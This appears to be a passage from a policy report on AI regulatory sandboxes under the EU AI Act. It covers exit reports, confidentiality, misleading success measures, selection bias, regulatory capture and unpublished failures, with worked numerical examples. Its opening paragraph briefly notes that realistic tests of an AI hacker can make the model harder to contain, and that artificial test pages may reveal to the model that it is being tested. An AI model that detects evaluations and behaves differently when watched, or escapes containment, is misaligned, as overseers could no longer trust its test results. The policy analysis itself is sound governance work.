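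More realistic tests also help, but they can make the model harder to contain. The most convincing test of an AI hacker would include the live internet, as AISI's did in July. A copy of the internet is much safer, but a page that never changes or an email that nobody answers may reveal to the model that it is in a test.

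## Closing a test and judging whether the sandbox worked

A sandbox test ends when the participant completes the plan or withdraws, when the authority stops it, or when time runs out. The authority then has to record what happened in a form that other people can use. After several tests, it also has to find out whether the sandbox made products safer or improved the rules.

### How a test ends

The recruitment start-up's test is due to finish on 31 March 2028. Under the European Commission's draft rules, the authority then compares the work with the objectives in the sandbox plan. The start-up can complete the test even if its tool doesn't pass. If the tool misses 12% of suitable women, it fails its threshold, but regulators have still learned something.

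A participant can also ask to leave early, though under the draft it should give reasons. Some firms run out of money, as one did in the AI Airlock's pilot, and others may leave because the results look bad. The draft requires the exit report within two months of "completing participation", so it is unclear whether a firm that quits gets one. The sandbox plan should require a report however the test ends, so that a firm can't avoid a bad one by leaving a week early.

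The authority can stop a test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can reduce. If the tool put nearly every applicant over 60 in the bottom half, the authority could suspend the test while the start-up looked for the cause, and end it permanently if no correction worked. The draft also allows suspension when a participant breaches the conditions in its plan, even if nobody is in danger. Suspension is reasonable if the start-up installs an unapproved model, but would be harsh if it only sent a form late.

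The Act requires the authority to tell the EU's AI Office about any suspension, but the draft mentions this duty only for a "termination". The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) asked the Commission to clarify that the duty also covers temporary suspensions. It should, because a fault that causes a two-week pause in one country may also exist in a similar product in another.

If the end date passes without an extension, the test stops even if the start-up has too few results. Recruiters must then handle any open applications without the ranking, and the start-up must delete the volunteers' CVs as it promised. The plan should list who does each job and by when.

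### What the exit report contains

A participant can receive two documents. The written proof, which the authority issues on request, is the shorter one. Under the draft, it lists the types of activity the firm carried out successfully and the legal requirements the authority examined, and states whether the firm completed the project. The exit report adds:

- the main regulatory issues and how the participants resolved them
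- recommendations, tools and benchmarks that others could reuse
- any serious incidents
- lessons for similar cases.

The start-up's written proof might therefore show that it tested its tool for bias but not that the tool failed. An employer or an official in another country should ask for both documents.

The draft does not require even the exit report to include the most useful facts: the number of cases, the error rates, the model version and what was left untested. An authority could meet the minimum by writing that the start-up "examined fairness for women and older applicants". The authority should add the figures and the thresholds from the sandbox plan.

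### Who may read it

Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, even the Commission and the AI Board need the provider's agreement to read the report. The draft lets the authority publish key findings that are not confidential, but the EDPS found it unclear whether this applies only when the participant refuses to publish the full report. If so, the authority would publish the full report when the participant agrees and could publish only the key findings when it refuses. The authority should be able to publish a short summary in either case, because few people will read a long technical report.

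The draft limits confidentiality by requiring the authority to keep secure records of each project and to give further information to market surveillance authorities if they later investigate the product. Those authorities can therefore learn about faults that were never made public, but they cannot see sensitive operational data about policing, border control, immigration or asylum.

### Evidence without approval

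The rules for high-risk recruitment software apply from 2 December 2027, so the start-up must complete a conformity assessment before it sells its tool. It carries out this assessment itself and can use the exit report as evidence that it tested for bias. If a market surveillance authority later questions the tool, the report should save some repeated work. But the report covers only bias in version 2.3, so it is no evidence about cybersecurity and only weak evidence about version 3.

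Under the adopted recitals in Europalov, neither joining nor leaving a sandbox amounts to approval to sell the system. Harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, but Marcelin reports that only one for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Until more are ready, an exit report may be one of the better pieces of evidence a small provider can get.

### What an outsider can check

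The EU's rules on exit reports are only weeks old, so the MHRA's published account of the AI Airlock pilot is a better example of what an exit report can include. Its case study of SmartGuideline, the tool that answers doctors' questions about clinical guidelines, states how many answers contained invented statements.

An outsider can use those counts to confirm that the gap between SmartGuideline and ChatGPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance, and to work out how high the true error rate could be. They can also see that the comparison favours SmartGuideline, because the doctors based their questions on the same guidelines that the tool draws its answers from.

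Readers cannot check whether the reviewers recognised every invented statement, and the MHRA could not either, because it did not have the test data. If the reviewers caught only 80% of the errors, the upper limit for SmartGuideline's error rate would rise from about 0.7% to 0.9%. That would hardly change the conclusion here, but it might if the results were closer. An authority could reduce the doubt cheaply by having an independent doctor review 50 randomly chosen answers.

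The case study still gives more information than the EU draft requires. Under the draft, a European authority could report that looking up approved sources "reduced invented answers" without giving any numbers.

### Four measures and how they mislead

CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026) recommends setting the criteria for success before testing begins and not judging the sandbox only by how many products reach the market. The policy note summarises a workshop and written comments, so it offers informed opinions rather than results. Its advice is sound, because an authority that chooses its measures afterwards can pick ones that make the sandbox look successful.

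| Aim | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Serious incidents after launch | Sandbox firms may report more of their incidents than other firms do |
| Time to market | Months until lawful launch | The authority may leave out the time spent in the sandbox |
| Better rules | Number of rules or guides changed | A trivial or harmful change counts as much as a useful one |
| Cost | Public spending per participant | A sandbox can be cheap because officials do very little |

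To judge safety, the authority should collect incident data in the same way from participants and from similar firms outside the sandbox. It can also count serious faults that firms corrected before launch, though this number rises when firms arrive with worse products. CybeRights Center suggests recording how often human reviewers overrule a system, but a low rate could mean either that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

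Time to market should be measured from when a firm applies to the sandbox or begins its own preparations. Suppose sandbox firms complete their conformity assessment in three months and other firms take six. Counting only the assessment, the sandbox saves three months. But the sandbox firms first spent three months waiting for a decision, two agreeing on a plan and six testing, for a total of 14 months. If the other firms tested on their own for six months, they took 12 months in total. The sandbox firms were therefore two months slower, although their products may be better for it. The average time to market also should not leave out firms that never launch.

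Cost per participant can also make a good sandbox look bad. If an authority spends €600,000 on 12 firms, each place costs €50,000, which may be more than the firm gains. But if a guide based on the sandbox saves 300 other firms €3,000 each in legal advice, those firms save €900,000 in total. The authority should also ask whether an ordinary advice service could have produced the same guide for less. CybeRights Center finds little solid economic analysis of what participants gain, and recommends that authorities commission some. Such a study should include the hours that firms spend on meetings and paperwork.

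Under the adopted recitals, the Commission and the AI Board should jointly evaluate the EU's sandboxes, and an independent body may do the work. An independent evaluator would be better, since the Commission proposed the sandboxes and supports their development.

### How a useless sandbox can look effective

Suppose 100 firms apply to a sandbox that has no effect at all. Forty are strong and have an 80% chance of launching a compliant product within two years. The other 60 are weak and have a 30% chance. The authority picks 20 firms and is good at recognising strong ones. On average, the results would be:

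| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong firms | 18 | 22 |
| Weak firms | 2 | 58 |
| Successful launches | 15 | 35 |
| Success rate | 75% | 44% |

The authority could truthfully announce that its participants were far more likely to succeed, even though the sandbox did not change any firm's chance of success. The 31-point gap comes entirely from selection. Researchers faced the same difficulty with Britain's financial sandbox.

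A lottery would remove this false effect. The authority could set a minimum standard, which in this example only the 40 strong firms meet, and draw 20 of them at random. The firms admitted and the firms that lost the draw would then both have a success rate of about 80%. The authority could hold a separate draw for small firms to respect their priority.

One draw is not enough, however, because with 20 firms in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 25 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 120 firms in each group. A small country would need many years to reach that number, so several authorities should use the same design and combine their results.

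The success rate must include every firm that won a place in the sandbox. Suppose 20 firms win places, 16 succeed, and the other four withdraw early and fail. If the authority counts only the firms that completed the test, the success rate rises from 80% to 100%.

If a lottery is politically impossible, researchers can compare firms that barely earned a place with firms that barely missed one. A firm that scored 15 points is probably much like one that scored 14. This method uses the ordinary selection process, but few firms will be close enough to the cutoff for this comparison.

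Both methods require information about rejected firms. The draft allows voluntary follow-up only with former participants, who alone cannot provide a comparison. Authorities should ask every applicant for permission to contact it again after two years. Even a good comparison will understate the benefit if rejected firms also learn from the sandbox's published guides.

### When officials start to think like the firm

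Regulatory capture occurs when an authority begins to serve the firms it supervises instead of the public. In a sandbox, this can happen without bribery or even lobbying. Officials who meet the recruitment start-up every week and depend on its engineers to explain the model may come to see each problem as the engineers do. They never meet the applicants the tool would reject. An official who hopes to work in the industry also has a reason to be agreeable.

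CybeRights Center suggests that colleagues review the work of the officials running the sandbox, and that groups such as trade unions and patients' representatives sit on decision-making committees. Affected people may need money and time to take part, since a volunteer cannot match a company's paid staff. One contributor also proposes letting people harmed by a test hold the state liable, which would give the authority a financial reason to be careful.

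Utah offers some evidence that outside criticism helps. After the state's medical board objected to Doctronic's prescription pilot, officials tightened its conditions. The board may not have caused every change, but the doctors raised medical concerns that the original agreement had not resolved. In Norway, Secure Practice hid individual profiles from employers after consulting employees and trade unions, but lawyers might have recommended this anyway.

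### When publicity looks like approval

The start-up could truthfully advertise its tool as "tested with the national AI regulator", but many employers would probably think the regulator had approved it. The Regulatory Review reports critics' concern that sandboxes create a "façade of regulatory legitimacy" without dealing with systemic risk. For recruitment software, that risk could include thousands of employers rejecting the same people.

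As a condition of entry, the authority could require participants to use fixed wording in their advertising. The start-up's might read: "Tested on applications for customer service jobs. Not approved by the regulator. Not assessed for disabled applicants." This is more useful than a general disclaimer because an employer can see what the test left out.

How well such wording works is uncertain. In the Airlock's workshop on Numan's coach, disclaimers mattered less to participants once they saw what the product did. An authority could test this by showing 200 recruiters an advertisement with the wording and another 200 the same advertisement without it, then asking both groups whether the regulator had approved the tool. If the wording made little difference, the authority could ban any mention of the sandbox in advertising.

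### Failures that nobody publishes

Since publishing an exit report requires the provider's consent, outsiders may see mostly good results. Suppose six of 12 projects succeed. All six successful firms agree to publish their reports, but only one of the others does. Readers then see a success rate of 86% (six of seven reports) instead of 50%. They also miss the lessons from the five unpublished failures, so other firms may repeat the same mistakes.

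CybeRights Center advises authorities to treat a lack of failures as a sign of under-reporting. It recommends confidential technical files for regulators and a substantial public version. A public register would make public reporting harder to avoid. It could list each project's test question when the firm enters and the outcome when the firm leaves. The firm would agree to publication before anyone knew the results, and the register would not need to reveal the firm's code or data.

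Regulators can publish poor results, as the MHRA did in the Airlock when it named Philips and reported how often the company's AI judge disagreed with radiologists. It is less clear how many firms would stay away if publication were compulsory. An authority could require it for one group of participants and see whether applications fall.

### Whether participants gain an unfair advantage

Participants get free advice, early knowledge of how officials interpret the law, and perhaps a faster conformity assessment. A competitor that missed the application deadline gets none of this. The sandbox may also favour firms that can spare a lawyer for six months, even though small firms pay no fee. CybeRights Center warns that long, open-ended projects are hardest on small organisations, and recommends predictable time limits.

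The best remedy is for the authority to publish its general answers at once rather than wait for the exit report. For example, if it tells the start-up how much human oversight the Act requires when recruiters never open half of the applications, publishing the general answer lets competitors use it without seeing the start-up's software.

Spain's guidelines do this for firms outside its pilot, but nobody seems to have measured whether rejected applicants caught up with the participants. Spain could ask both groups how long compliance took and how much outside advice they bought.

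### Tracing a rule back to a test

To show that a sandbox changed a rule, researchers need to find a problem that appeared in a test, a record of officials drawing a lesson from it, and a later rule or guide that applies the lesson. They also need reason to think the change would not have happened anyway. The best-documented cases so far meet only part of this standard.

| Sandbox | What followed | Link to the tests |
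|---|---|---|
| Spain's AI pilot | Guidelines on the AI Act, December 2025 | Strong overall, but not traced to particular projects |
| Utah's work on mental health | A chatbot law in 2025 | Weak for the ElizaChat pilot, stronger for the office's research |
| Utah's prescription pilot | Stricter conditions for Doctronic | Direct, but limited to the sandbox itself |
| Britain's AI Airlock | 71 recommendations | Direct, but recommendations are not yet rules |

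Spain is the clearest case of a sandbox leading to official guidance, since Marcelin credits the pilot with making the guidelines possible. To show how the pilot shaped them, Spain would have to show, for example, that officials changed their advice on checking training data after seeing a recruitment firm struggle with it. Otherwise, it is hard to know how much of the guidance they could have written without the pilot.

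In Britain, draft regulations from 2026 provide for change plans like the one NHS England tried in the Airlock, but this similarity does not show that the test led to the draft. The draft would not even cover NHS England's own tool.

CybeRights Center writes that many sandboxes have led regulators to clarify their guidance rather than relax their rules, but it gives no examples. It proposes a European repository of results and a database linking each project to articles of the AI Act. These would help researchers find problems and lessons. Authorities should also number their recommendations and report each year which ones the government has adopted, rejected or not yet answered.

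The policy note also proposes that authorities agree in advance that nobody will use failed tests to argue for weaker rules. This would stop a company from treating its own poor work as proof that a safeguard is impossible, but it goes too far. The government should change a requirement if ten competent firms fail to meet it and the tests show that it protects nobody. If only one of the ten fails, that firm needs to improve its product. An authority can tell these cases apart only if it tests several similar products and publishes the failures along with the successes.
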